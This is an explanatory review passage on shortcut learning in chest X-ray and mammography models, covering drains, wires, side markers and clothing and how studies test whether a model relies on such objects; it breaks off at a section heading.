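A model that relies on drains can perform differently for men and women if drains are more common in one sex. Researchers knew that chest X-ray models had gaps in performance between the sexes, but not why. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) reports that cropping the breasts out of the images did not remove the gaps, and concludes that unknown features of each dataset caused them.

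Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, looked for shortcuts using slice discovery, which groups images that produce similar activity inside the network. A person then inspects the groups with the best and worst predictions. This inspection pointed to drains as a shortcut. The network's confidence in a pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was present, even in images with no pneumothorax, so drains can cause false alarms as well as help with detection.

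Among the CheXpert images without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men's and 14.7% of women's showed a drain. In a test set with these proportions, the AUROC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When Olesen and colleagues made the share of images with drains the same for both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

This is good evidence that drains contribute to the gap, but weaker evidence that they explain all of it. The test used 972 labelled images, and the labellers stopped once they had 300 pneumothoraces with drains, so the mix of images was not fully natural. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also found higher AUROCs for women in test sets where no negative image had a drain and either all or none of the pneumothorax images did, so different drain rates cannot account for that result.

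For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, the same technique pointed to heart-monitor wires. Olesen and colleagues labelled 100 images from each group by eye. The table gives the share of each group that showed wires.

| | Worst-predicted group | Best-predicted group |
|---|---|---|
| Images without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| Images with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The model did badly on patients who had wires but no atelectasis and well on patients who had both, as one would expect if wires raised the score. Olesen and colleagues did not equalise the wires and test again, as they had with drains, so it is still a hypothesis that wires explain the sex gap for atelectasis. The table also does not separate the effect of wires from the effect of whatever accompanies them, such as bedside imaging.

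### Side markers and other text

A side marker is not a treatment, and it appears on X-rays of healthy and ill people alike. It can still carry information. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study by Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and collaborators, who used 40,561 X-rays of the upper limb from MURA, a public collection from Stanford. They trained the same type of network, DenseNet-121, to separate normal from abnormal images under three conditions:

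| What the network received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original image | 0.844 |
| The image with a black box over the marker | 0.857 |
| The marker alone, with the anatomy removed | 0.638 |

The third row shows that the markers predicted the diagnosis better than chance. A radiologist also inspected heat maps for 500 test images. These maps are meant to show which parts of an image influenced the output. For the network trained on original images, 89% of the maps highlighted the markers. After the researchers covered the markers, 91% highlighted anatomy such as bones.

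The heat maps make the problem look larger than the AUROCs do. Covering the markers raised the AUROC by only 0.013, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.02), according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021). The network trained on original images scored far above 0.638, so it must have used a good deal of anatomy, whatever the heat maps highlighted. The black box covering each marker may also have left some information behind, since it still shows where the marker was.

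Yi and his collaborators could not tell which aspect of the markers was responsible. One possibility is the technologist's initials. If some technologists mostly X-ray injured patients and others mostly do routine follow-ups, their initials would predict the result, just as a hospital's watermark can predict pneumonia.

Researchers at the University of Washington ran a more direct test on COVID-19 models by swapping the text between images. Developers of these models had often taken their positive images from one source and their negatives from another, such as a collection that predated the pandemic. This is an extreme form of the clinic-and-hospital example, because an image's source then predicts its label almost perfectly.

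According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee built a model representative of dozens of published ones, then varied it to produce hundreds more. Some heat maps highlighted the lungs, and others text, arrows or the corners of the image. The team then paired COVID-positive images with COVID-negative ones and swapped the written text within each pair. The models' performance changed, which shows that the text affected their output. Physics World doesn't give the size of the effect.

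As well as text, the models used differences in how patients were positioned, according to the university's Allen School (2021). The team found that changing the network's design made little difference, while changing the data made a lot. They recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

### "Wiring" in a general-purpose model

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFlamingo-4B, which, unlike the models discussed so far, was not built for medical images. It is a fairly small open model that takes images and text and produces text. Without training it for the task, they prompted it to label 400 CheXpert images, half from each class, as normal or abnormal.

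They then tested about 10,000 English words as possible explanations. A second model scored how well each word matched each image. From these scores, the researchers worked out which direction in OpenFlamingo's internal activity corresponded to each word, and calculated how a small step in that direction would change the probability of the answer "abnormal". "Wiring" had one of the strongest effects. The X-rays that matched it best showed heart-monitor wires, pacemaker leads and other devices.

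This method should be better than simple correlation at finding what a model uses. In a trial with artificial shapes, Janizek and colleagues trained models to treat a feature as evidence against a label, then tested them on images where the two appeared together. Their method identified the direction of the feature's effect correctly 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a purely correlational method. For skin images, they confirmed a suspected shortcut by adding purple dots, like a dermatologist's pen marks, and measuring how the model's output changed. They report no similar test for X-rays, such as adding or erasing a wire, so the "wiring" result is a strong but unconfirmed lead.

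Janizek and colleagues call wiring an obvious shortcut because it shows that a doctor was worried, not what is wrong with the patient. This is debatable when the question is as vague as "normal or abnormal?", since a person with a pacemaker does have a heart problem and it is reasonable to call their X-ray abnormal. Relying on wiring would be much harder to defend in a model asked about pneumonia.

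### Which of this applies to buttons and necklaces?

Metal zips and necklaces stand out on X-rays, as drains, wires and side markers do, but plastic buttons don't. Buttons and necklaces lie in roughly the same place on most people, as side markers do. This probably makes them easier to learn, but a consistent position isn't essential, since models learned to use drains and wires, which run differently in every patient. Most fasteners are small, which makes them less likely shortcuts than wires and drains, which can cross much of the chest. Side markers are small too, and covering them changed the AUROC only slightly.

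Clothing could also become informative through its link to the care setting, much as a heart-monitor wire might, and in this respect it is more like the wire than the drain. The wire does not treat atelectasis, so if it predicts atelectasis, that is probably because monitored patients are sicker. A necklace, however, would more often be a sign of health.

What does not carry over is the drain's direct link to the diagnosis. Doctors insert a drain because they have found a pneumothorax, but nobody puts on a necklace because of one. This makes a large difference to how much the object can reveal. For a model that detects one object and nothing else, the AUROC is

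½ + ½ × (share of diseased images with the object − share of negative images with it)

With the Munich figures of 73% and 13%, a model that detected only tubes would score 0.80. In the upper-limb study, using the markers alone gave a score of 0.638. For clothing, the invented clinic-and-hospital example gives 0.53 at the average rate in Ajlan's clinics. Drains are therefore close to a worst case, and a gap as large as theirs would be surprising for buttons unless clothing and disease were unusually strongly linked in a dataset.

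Testing a model at another hospital is more likely to expose a shortcut based on necklaces than one based on drains. What patients take off for an X-ray varies between hospitals, but doctors nearly everywhere use drains to treat pneumothorax.

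## How much do clothing and jewellery themselves reduce a model's accuracy?

Nobody has a good figure for how much clothing and jewellery reduce the accuracy of modern neural networks. The one study that seems to have measured directly how buttons, bra clips and jewellery affect a diagnostic system's scores dates from 2013 and used an older kind of system. In that study, the objects made healthy people's X-rays score about as high as those of people with disease. Tests of newer software suggest a smaller effect, with false alarms on perhaps a few in every hundred X-rays that show an object. However, the objects in those tests were nearly all medical devices.

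### Erasing the objects from tuberculosis X-rays

Hogeweg, Sánchez and colleagues (2013) developed a method to find and erase foreign objects and evaluated it on 257 chest X-rays (*Foreign object detection and removal to improve automated analysis of chest radiographs*). The objects included medical devices as well as external objects, and the results combine the two.

The method first estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to an object. A k-nearest-neighbours (kNN) classifier finds the k hand-labelled examples most similar to the pixel and uses the share of them that belong to objects as the probability. The method then groups high-probability pixels into objects, cleans up the result, and fills each object's outline with artificial lung texture, a form of inpainting.

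Hogeweg and colleagues' method detected objects well, finding 95.6% of them with an average of one false detection per four images. The AUROC for single pixels was 0.949, but they calculated this only within the unobscured parts of the lungs, so it may not hold for a necklace at the throat.

They then ran a texture-based system for detecting tuberculosis on normal and diseased X-rays, before and after erasing the objects. Before the objects were erased, normal images containing them scored about as high as diseased images. Afterwards, normal images scored about the same whether or not they had contained objects, and diseased images scored higher on average than both groups of normal images.

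Erasing a button doesn't change the patient's lungs, so the objects themselves must have raised the scores. This looks like mimicry, because a metal edge produces a texture unlike healthy lung. A shortcut would give the same result, but only if objects also happened to be more common on the diseased images used to train the system. The experiment didn't test obscuring, because replacing an object with artificial texture cannot restore the disease it hid.

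An effect this large would matter a great deal. Suppose a system has an AUROC of 0.80 on images without objects, and a fifth of healthy people's X-rays show one, close to the 18% average in Ajlan's Saudi clinics. If those images score like diseased ones, the system can only guess between the two, and the overall AUROC falls to

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74

That drop understates the harm, because all of it falls on people with a visible object. A threshold that catches 80% of diseased people would also flag about 80% of the healthy people in this group. Among 1,000 healthy people screened, about 160 of the 200 with a visible object would be wrongly flagged.

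The same may not be true of a neural network. The tuberculosis system relied on texture measurements that researchers had designed by hand, and these probably did little to help it tell a zip from diseased lung. A network learns its own features during training. If its training set contains plenty of healthy people with buttons, each false alarm on one of them adjusts the weights so that buttons count for less.

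### False nodules in newer software

Neural networks can learn to ignore medical devices most of the time. In *A robust convolutional neural network for lung nodule detection*, Schultheiss, Schober and colleagues (2020) trained RetinaNet, a network that draws boxes around suspected nodules, on 411 chest X-rays. It found 43 of the 65 nodules in 75 test images, with 26 false alarms. Two radiologists, who had ten seconds per image, averaged 42 nodules and 28 false alarms.

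The researchers then tested the network on 59 other X-rays, all with foreign objects. It mistook an object for a nodule on two of them. One was a port, a small chamber implanted under the skin for giving drugs, and the other was a heart monitor electrode. That is an error rate of 3.4%, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 12%.

Both errors are cases of mimicry involving medical devices. The whole test involved such devices, and none of the X-rays showed a button or a necklace. Ports appeared in 26 X-rays, heart-monitor equipment in 21, surgical clips in 10, wires that hold the breastbone together after surgery in 5, and pacemakers in 3, with some images showing more than one type of device.

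The network had also been trained on images with foreign objects. Of the 257 training images from the researchers' own hospital in Munich, 90 contained foreign objects, and 46 of those showed a port. People had outlined the real nodules in these images, so the network could learn that a port was part of the background. A network trained on few images of coat buttons might do worse with them. A second network outlined the lungs so that the program could discard any box outside the chest. This would remove a false nodule on an earring, but not one on a button over the lung. Schultheiss and colleagues did not measure whether devices hid real nodules, so the 3.4% does not account for that effect.

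X-rays of patients who come from home are a better test of clothing's effect, since few of these patients are attached to monitors. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial Samsung product on 5,722 consecutive chest X-rays that family doctors in Sheffield had requested. Ninety-two of the patients had lung cancer. The software gave false alarms on 943 of the images without cancer (16.8%), compared with 110 (2.0%) for radiologists' reports.

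Maiter and colleagues reviewed the false alarms to find their causes. Normal anatomy played a part in 69.9%, disease other than cancer in 31.2%, and technical factors in 4.8%. These percentages add up to more than 100, so some false alarms had more than one cause. Technical factors contributed to about 45 false alarms, or 0.8% of the 5,630 images without cancer.

If clothing counted as a technical factor, as seems likely, it contributed at most 0.8%, and probably less. The main text gives no separate count for clothing, and its pictures of false alarms include a pacemaker and a breast implant but no clothing.

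However, 0.8% is a share of all the X-rays, and most of them may have shown no clothing. The risk for a patient with a visible button could be much higher. The table estimates this risk if clothing had caused all 45 false alarms. The rate of visible clothing in Sheffield is unknown, so the table uses the lowest, average and highest rates from Ajlan's clinics.

| Share of X-rays showing clothing | Number of X-rays | Share of those with a false alarm from clothing, at most |
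|---|---|---|
| 4% | 225 | 20% |
| 18% | 1,013 | 4.4% |
| 36% | 2,027 | 2.2% |

The Sheffield results rule out an effect like the one in the tuberculosis study unless clothing was rare, but each person who keeps a shirt on could still face a risk of several per cent.

Maiter and colleagues also ask whether the "normal" images used to train the software included clothing. Its developers trained it on 17,210 X-rays from one South Korean centre and did not clearly report what counted as normal. If that centre gave everyone a gown, the software would have had few examples of buttons to learn from.

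Phrases such as "external foreign bodies" do not always refer to clothing. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024) tested another commercial product, InferRead DR Chest, on 1,506 patients in Greifswald, Germany. The software reported nodules in 249 patients, and radiologists who knew its findings rejected 173 of those reports. Kromrey and colleagues list external foreign bodies among the causes, but their pictured example is an oxygen hose, a medical device. Another hose crossed a rib, and the software reported a fracture.

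They give no count for each kind of object, so it is unclear how many of the 173 involved clothing, if any. They also excluded poor-quality X-rays, which may have removed some of the films on which clothing was most intrusive.

### Evidence that objects are a minor cause

Some reviews of software errors hardly mention objects. *Clinical outcomes and actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected* lists the causes of 22 false nodules. Seven were bone, six were blood vessels or lymph nodes, and most of the rest were fluid or other features of the chest. Two had no explanation. None was attributed to a worn object or a device, but with only 22 cases, the true share could still be as high as 15%.

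*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) shows X-rays on which commercial software correctly handled heart-monitor electrodes and leads, breastbone wires, and the metal markers that staff stick on to show where the nipples are. The false nodules in the paper were parts of the patient's own body, such as the shoulder blade, the breast and blood vessels seen end-on. An underexposed X-ray caused another false alarm, for fluid around the lungs.

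These are selected cases, with no count of how many X-rays had electrodes. They are consistent with the findings of Schultheiss and colleagues, who found a false nodule on one of 21 X-rays with heart-monitor equipment. At that rate, a set of ten such X-rays would have no false nodules 61% of the time. The cases make it unlikely that current software routinely mistakes electrodes for nodules, but they include no clothing or jewellery.

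Plastic buttons may cause more trouble than electrodes or wires, because software that reports nipples as nodules might well do the same with a plastic button over the lung. A nipple is a small lump of soft tissue on the surface of the chest, and acrylic casts nearly the same shadow as soft tissue. Nipples are among the causes of false nodules in Sheffield and Greifswald and in the cases that Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues show. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* also attributes some errors to nipples in its set of 458 normal X-rays, where the software marked 112 as abnormal.

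Buttons have sharper rims than nipples, and many have holes. On an ordinary shirt they run down the middle of the chest, mostly over the spine and heart, so a button on a breast pocket, which lies over the lung, is a greater concern.

Necklace chains, straps and the edges of thick clothing form lines, so they are more likely than disc-shaped objects to resemble a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), whose edge shows as a thin line. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists tubes and skin folds, but not clothing, among the known causes of false pneumothorax reports. Clothing could plausibly have the same effect.

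False alarms of all kinds remain common in recent screening software. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) ran three research models from the Japanese company LPIXEL on 5,784 normal X-rays from a health screening programme. The models made 0.065, 0.081 and 0.147 false marks per examination, compared with 0.002 for the doctors who had read the X-rays first. The comparison is biased in the doctors' favour because the set contained only X-rays that the programme had already judged normal.

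Yoshida and colleagues did not count what caused the false marks or mention clothing. If technical factors had the same share as in Sheffield, they would account for three to seven false marks per 1,000 examinations, and clothing for some of those. This estimate is rough because the software, the patients and the undressing routine all differ.

### Similar markers, different effects

For modern networks, the closest measurement of how much an object changes AUROC comes from breast X-rays. Counts of false alarms do not show this change. In *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024) labelled objects in 22,012 mammograms by hand, trained a detector on those labels, and used it to find the same types of object in all 398,458 images of the public EMBED collection. They then trained a ResNet-18 network to separate normal mammograms from those with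 any finding, benign or cancerous.

The objects were breast implants, devices such as pacemakers, and two kinds of small marker that staff place on the skin for the radiologist, a circle to show a mole and a triangle to show a lump that someone has felt. None was clothing or jewellery. The middle column below comes from the detector's counts for the whole collection, which includes some images that Schueppert and colleagues left out of training.

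| Object in the image | Share of images with a finding | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 0.86 |
| Circular marker (mole) | 18.4% | 0.86 |
| Triangular marker (lump) | 66.5% | 0.79 |
| Breast implant | 19.0% | 0.72 |
| Device, such as a pacemaker | 28.5% | 0.83 |

Circles and triangles are both small, bright shapes on the skin, but only triangles went with a lower AUROC. Findings were no more common on images with circles than on images with no such shape, but they were more than three times as common on images with triangles. The network classified nearly all the images with triangles as abnormal, including many normal ones, as would be expected if it had learned to use the triangle as a shortcut.

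The same researchers trained a second network to grade breast density. Its accuracy was 0.78 on images with triangles and 0.80 on images with no objects, so triangles did little harm in a task where they carried no information about the answer. Implants lowered the accuracy to 0.67. Images with implants also had the lowest AUROC in the table, even though findings were about as common with implants as without. The most likely reason is that an implant is large and dense and hides breast tissue, though the network may also have had too few examples to learn from.

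The triangles may not be the only cause of the lower AUROC. Women with a lump but a normal result may also have breast tissue that is harder to judge. Schueppert and colleagues did not erase the triangles and run the network again, which would have separated the two explanations.

A button that appears equally often on healthy and ill people should behave more like the circle. Circles appear on about a tenth of the collection, so the network probably had thousands to learn from, whereas a dataset might contain far fewer examples of any one kind of clothing. If clothing is linked to disease, a button could behave more like the triangle, though the effect should usually be smaller because its link to a finding is less direct than the triangle's. The triangle's gap of 0.07 is less than half the gap of 0.17 in the original chest-drain study.

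### Tuberculosis software and vision-language models

No published study seems to have compared a modern network's accuracy on chest X-rays with and without clothing or jewellery. Several recent papers measure something else, although their titles or subjects make them look like such comparisons.

*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* compared 12 products against a laboratory test for the disease. Six did as well as an expert reader, including one from JF Healthcare, the company that published object-CXR. Most of the products did worse on people who had had tuberculosis before, and some were affected by the make of X-ray equipment. This last result shows that the products can be sensitive to how an X-ray is taken, but it does not isolate the effect of what people were wearing. The research that Roy and Santosh review is mostly about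 detecting buttons and similar objects, and much less about how they affect a diagnosis.

In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested five vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, on 200 chest X-rays, half of them normal. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average accuracy was 0.604, and mild artefacts reduced it by about 10%, to roughly 0.54. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images, had the largest drop, from 0.76 to 0.47, when the researchers added random noise.

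"Artefact" here means noise, motion blur, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation that software applies to the whole image. A zip leaves most of the image unchanged, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of its effect. The models are also several generations old.

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The best of eight models, MedGemma, correctly answered 84% of the questions on tubes and lines and 73% of those on implanted devices. These scores don't measure whether a device makes a model misdiagnose the patient.

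The main results have no category for clothing. This may be because the researchers used a language model to turn radiologists' reports into questions without looking at the images, and radiologists have little reason to mention a harmless button. Benchmarks and training labels that come from reports are likely to have the same gap.

### Measuring the effect of clothing

The cleanest comparison would use two X-rays of the same person, taken minutes apart, one with the object and one without. The person's anatomy and any disease would be the same in both, so any consistent difference in the model's output must come from the object or from small changes in position. The second X-ray would add little radiation. Schultheiss and colleagues give a dose of about 0.02 millisieverts for a frontal chest X-ray, compared with 4 to 18 for an ordinary chest CT. Still, an ethics committee might reasonably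 object to any exposure that does not help the patient.

Some pairs of X-rays with and without clothing probably exist already. When clothing spoils an X-ray, staff remove the clothing and take another, and a department that keeps its rejected images could match the two. These pairs would overstate the problem, because staff don't repeat an X-ray when a button is in a harmless place. Researchers could also lay buttons and chains on a phantom, an artificial chest made for testing equipment. Kromrey and colleagues mention that another group has already tested InferRead DR Chest on X-rays of phantoms. Researchers can X-ray a phantom any number of times, but it can't represent the variety of real chests.

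Pairing also allows a much smaller study. Suppose software raises false alarms on 17% of healthy people without an object, as in Sheffield. Suppose also that adding a button causes a new false alarm for 3% of people and removes one for 0.5%. Researchers would need about 440 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they compared different people with and without buttons, they would need about 3,750 in each group. A test of 59 X-rays could easily miss an effect of this size.

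Pairs of X-rays from healthy people would measure only how often the model mistakes an object for disease. To measure how often objects hide nodules, the study would also need patients with objects lying directly over known nodules. Researchers should record buttons, metal fasteners and jewellery separately from medical devices, and note whether each lies over the lung.

Researchers could also use paired X-rays to show that a model's score depends on an object far from the lungs, but not to explain why. To establish that the model learned a shortcut, they would need to know how often each kind of clothing appeared on diseased and healthy people in its training images. Developers of commercial software would have to label a sample of those images themselves or let outsiders do it.

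## How can one tell whether a model is relying on an object?

A model relies on an object if changing the object, and nothing else, changes the model's output. The easiest tests compare different patients or look at which parts of an image seem to matter. Because these tests don't change the object alone, they can raise a suspicion but not confirm it. The strongest tests edit the object in or out of one patient's X-ray and compare the model's scores. The studies below concern medical devices, side markers, artificial marks, patients' sex or other diseases, and none tested clothing or jewellery.

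### Comparing images with and without the object

The simplest test is to label every test image for the object and sort the images into four groups: diseased with the object, diseased without it, healthy with it and healthy without it. One then compares the false-positive rates of the two healthy groups, and the shares of diseased cases detected in the two diseased groups. A difference in performance between images with and without the object is called a subgroup gap, and its pattern gives a clue to the cause.

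| What the object does | Healthy people with the object | Diseased people with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like disease, or has become a sign of disease | More false alarms | More disease detected |
| Has become a sign of health | Fewer false alarms | More disease missed |
| Hides disease | Little change | More disease missed |

AUROC is most informative when calculated for diseased people without the object against healthy people with it, and then for diseased people with the object against healthy people without it, as in the Munich study of chest tubes. Comparing only images that show the object can hide a shortcut, as may have happened in the MedCLIP study.

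Even a large gap can arise without any shortcut, because people with and without the object may differ in how ill they are. Suppose a model ignores necklaces completely, and its scores follow a bell curve of the same width for healthy and diseased people. Its AUROC is then

Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose also that the diseased people with necklaces are outpatients with mild disease (d = 1), and those without are inpatients with severe disease (d = 2). The AUROC is 0.76 with necklaces and 0.92 without. That gap of 0.16 is almost as large as the one in the original chest-drain study, yet the necklace has no effect on the model.

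In this example the false-positive rate is the same in both groups. At a threshold that gives 10% false positives, the model detects 39% of the mild cases and 76% of the severe ones. Comparing false-positive rates among patients without the disease would therefore help, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because inpatients without the disease often have other conditions that could raise their rate too.

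*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) also points out that if pacemakers usually appear on X-rays that carry text markers, a drop in AUROC cannot show which of the two the model is using. Matching patients on age, severity and department narrows the possible explanations, but researchers can match only on recorded factors.

Images that show an object without the disease are the most useful for checking whether a model relies on that object, but a dataset may contain very few of them. In CANDID-PTX, a collection of X-rays for detecting pneumothorax, only 1% of images show a chest drain but no pneumothorax, and one test set drawn from it contained 16 such images. If a model raised false alarms on 8 of the 16, its true false-alarm rate on such images could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

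### Covering parts of the image

Masking tests whether a model can manage without the part of the image that should matter. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used 93,203 images from PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays, together with lung masks, which are computer-drawn outlines of the lungs. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on five versions of the images:

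- the full image
- everything except the lungs, cut along the outline
- everything except a rectangle around the lungs
- only the lungs, cut along the outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

The rectangle matters because blacking out only the lungs leaves their shape visible, and that shape can reveal a disease. Removing the rectangle also removes most of the heart.

When the researchers tested each network on images masked like its training images, the AUROC for fluid around the lungs was between 0.85 and 0.93. Even the networks that were never shown the rectangle scored at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident did far worse on similar images, finding 2 of the 35 instances of the study's five conditions in the images without lungs.

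For fluid, the networks trained on full images had an AUROC of 0.91 on full images, 0.86 on images without lungs and 0.47 on images with only the lungs, which is no better than guessing. Some of this reliance on areas outside the lungs may be legitimate, because fluid collects at the edges of the lungs and an outline that follows the air-filled part could leave the fluid outside the mask. The training images also never showed lungs alone on a black background, so the 0.47 may partly reflect unfamiliar images.

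Sourget and colleagues expected that networks trained on images with the lungs masked out would fail at another hospital, since shortcuts often belong to one dataset. On 22,004 NIH images, these networks had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full images. Networks trained on only the lungs, or only the rectangle around them, also did poorly, at 0.51 to 0.67. All the networks trained on masked images were tested on full NIH images, which looked quite different from their training images, so the drop isn't good evidence about shortcuts.

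Masking can show that something outside the lungs predicts the diagnosis, but not what it is. It could be a side marker, a wire, the scanner, the patient's build or a necklace. Covering only the necklace is a more specific test, though the patch still shows where the necklace was. Masking the background also leaves a button over the lung visible.

### Saliency maps

Researchers in the side-marker studies used heat maps called saliency maps. Grad-CAM, a common method for making them, combines the network's last internal feature maps, weighting each by its effect on the score. Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, hide patches of the image and measure how the output changes.

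Attribution maps sometimes highlight an object. Sourget and colleagues found SHAP maps in which both a pacemaker and the heart itself raised the score for an enlarged heart. Other maps highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason. A map of one image also cannot show a shortcut spread over the whole picture, such as a scanner's noise.

If a saliency map points to the wrong place, a doctor at a new hospital may know to distrust the prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on NIH images and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, counting each finding on each X-ray separately.

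An enrichment score was calculated for each map by dividing the share of the highlighting that falls on the chest by the share of the image that the chest takes up. A score of 1 means the highlighting is as dense on the chest as in the rest of the image. If the maps reveal errors, those for wrong predictions should have lower scores than those for correct ones.

They mostly didn't. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong, so there were many errors to catch. The table shows how well two signals separated DenseNet-121's correct positive findings from its wrong ones. The margin is how far the network's score was from its decision threshold.

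| Test site | AUROC using enrichment | AUROC using the margin |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding enrichment to an error detector based on the network's confidence was no more useful. The researchers could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi the addition made the DenseNet-121 detector worse by 0.023. Highlighting concentrated on the chest accompanied wrong findings slightly more often at the NIH but correct ones more often in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital was backwards at the other.

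One reason is that the map is not independent of the model's score. In a network like DenseNet-121, the score for a disease is essentially the average of the map, so the map only shows how the evidence behind that score is distributed over the image.

This is strong evidence against using saliency maps to catch individual errors, but less direct evidence about objects. A button or necklace over the chest would count as "chest" in the enrichment score, even if the network had mistaken it for disease. Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the disease in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists marked. If a map doesn't highlight a necklace, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

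### Pooling many maps

Single maps are noisy, but a pattern across a whole dataset may be more reliable. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues propose a method called OSCAR, which compares three models: the one under suspicion, a baseline, and one that predicts the suspected attribute, such as a necklace. The baseline is trained for the same diagnosis as the suspect model, but on data where the attribute is balanced between the sick and the healthy.

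OSCAR divides each saliency map into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and ranks them by importance. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per model. Finally, it takes the suspect model's and the attribute model's rankings, removes whatever the baseline's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left. A high correlation means the suspect model relies on the same regions as the attribute model, beyond what the diagnosis requires. The regions that contribute most to the correlation show where the shortcut may lie.

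The chest X-ray test used sex as the attribute. All but 50 of the suspect model's 10,000 training images showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. The correlation fell towards zero, as it should, when the researchers added more exceptions to the training data.

They also tried the popular alternative of checking whether a simple classifier can read the attribute from the model's internal activity. For the first type of network, the classifier predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.924 for the heavily biased model and 0.909 for the balanced one. Both models contained almost the same information about sex, although only the biased one seemed to depend on it. A classifier that can detect necklaces from a model's internal activity would therefore not show that necklaces affect the model's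 diagnoses.

OSCAR should suit necklaces better than drains, because it assumes that a given region means roughly the same thing in every image, and necklaces lie in roughly the same place. However, it depends on the quality of the saliency maps, and a correlation does not prove that the object changed the output. The balanced baseline also needs enough images in all four cells.

### Editing the object in or out

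A counterfactual image is a copy of an X-ray with one thing changed. If removing a pacemaker from the image changes the model's score for an enlarged heart, and the edit changed nothing else, the model relies on the pacemaker. As with paired X-rays, this test doesn't require matching patients.

Weng and colleagues make these edits with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. During training, the program adds random noise to real X-rays:

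xₜ = √aₜ·x₀ + √(1 − aₜ)·ε

Here x₀ is the original image, xₜ is the noisy one and ε is the noise. The number aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The network learns to estimate ε, and rearranging the equation then gives an estimate of the clean image. Their method, FastDiME, removes a pacemaker as follows:

1. Add noise to the X-ray until fine detail is lost but the patient's overall anatomy remains. On the X-rays, this took 160 of 400 noise levels.
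2. Estimate the clean image from the noisy one.
3. Run a pacemaker detector on the estimate, and calculate which small changes to the pixels would lower its score. A penalty discourages departures from the original.
4. Move to the next lower noise level, shifting the image in the direction from step 3.
5. From halfway through the process, mark the pixels where the estimate clearly differs from the original, and restore everything outside that area.
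6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

To add a pacemaker, step 3 raises the pacemaker detector's score instead of lowering it. This detector is separate from the diagnostic model being tested.

To check that the method measures reliance, the researchers used two medical devices as the objects. They trained networks on sets where 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images showed the object. In the 50% sets, the object carried no information about the disease.

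| Object and diagnosis | Diseased training images with the object | AUROC on images like the training set | AUROC on balanced images | Average change in score when removed | Average change in score when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
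| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The changes in score grow with the bias in the training data, so the method broadly works. But in the most biased network, removing a drain lowered the score by only 0.04, while adding one raised it by 0.22. This network plainly relied on drains, since its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 when they stopped being informative. The edits may have left traces of the drains behind. A small change after removal doesn't show that a model ignores an object, so it is safer to test both removal and addition.

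The direction of each change matters too. For the network trained on balanced pacemaker data, the average change was close to zero, but the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, was 0.12. Edits can evidently disturb a model's output even when the object isn't a shortcut, so a test that measures only the size of the changes would make such a model appear to rely on the object.

### When the editor has learned the same shortcut

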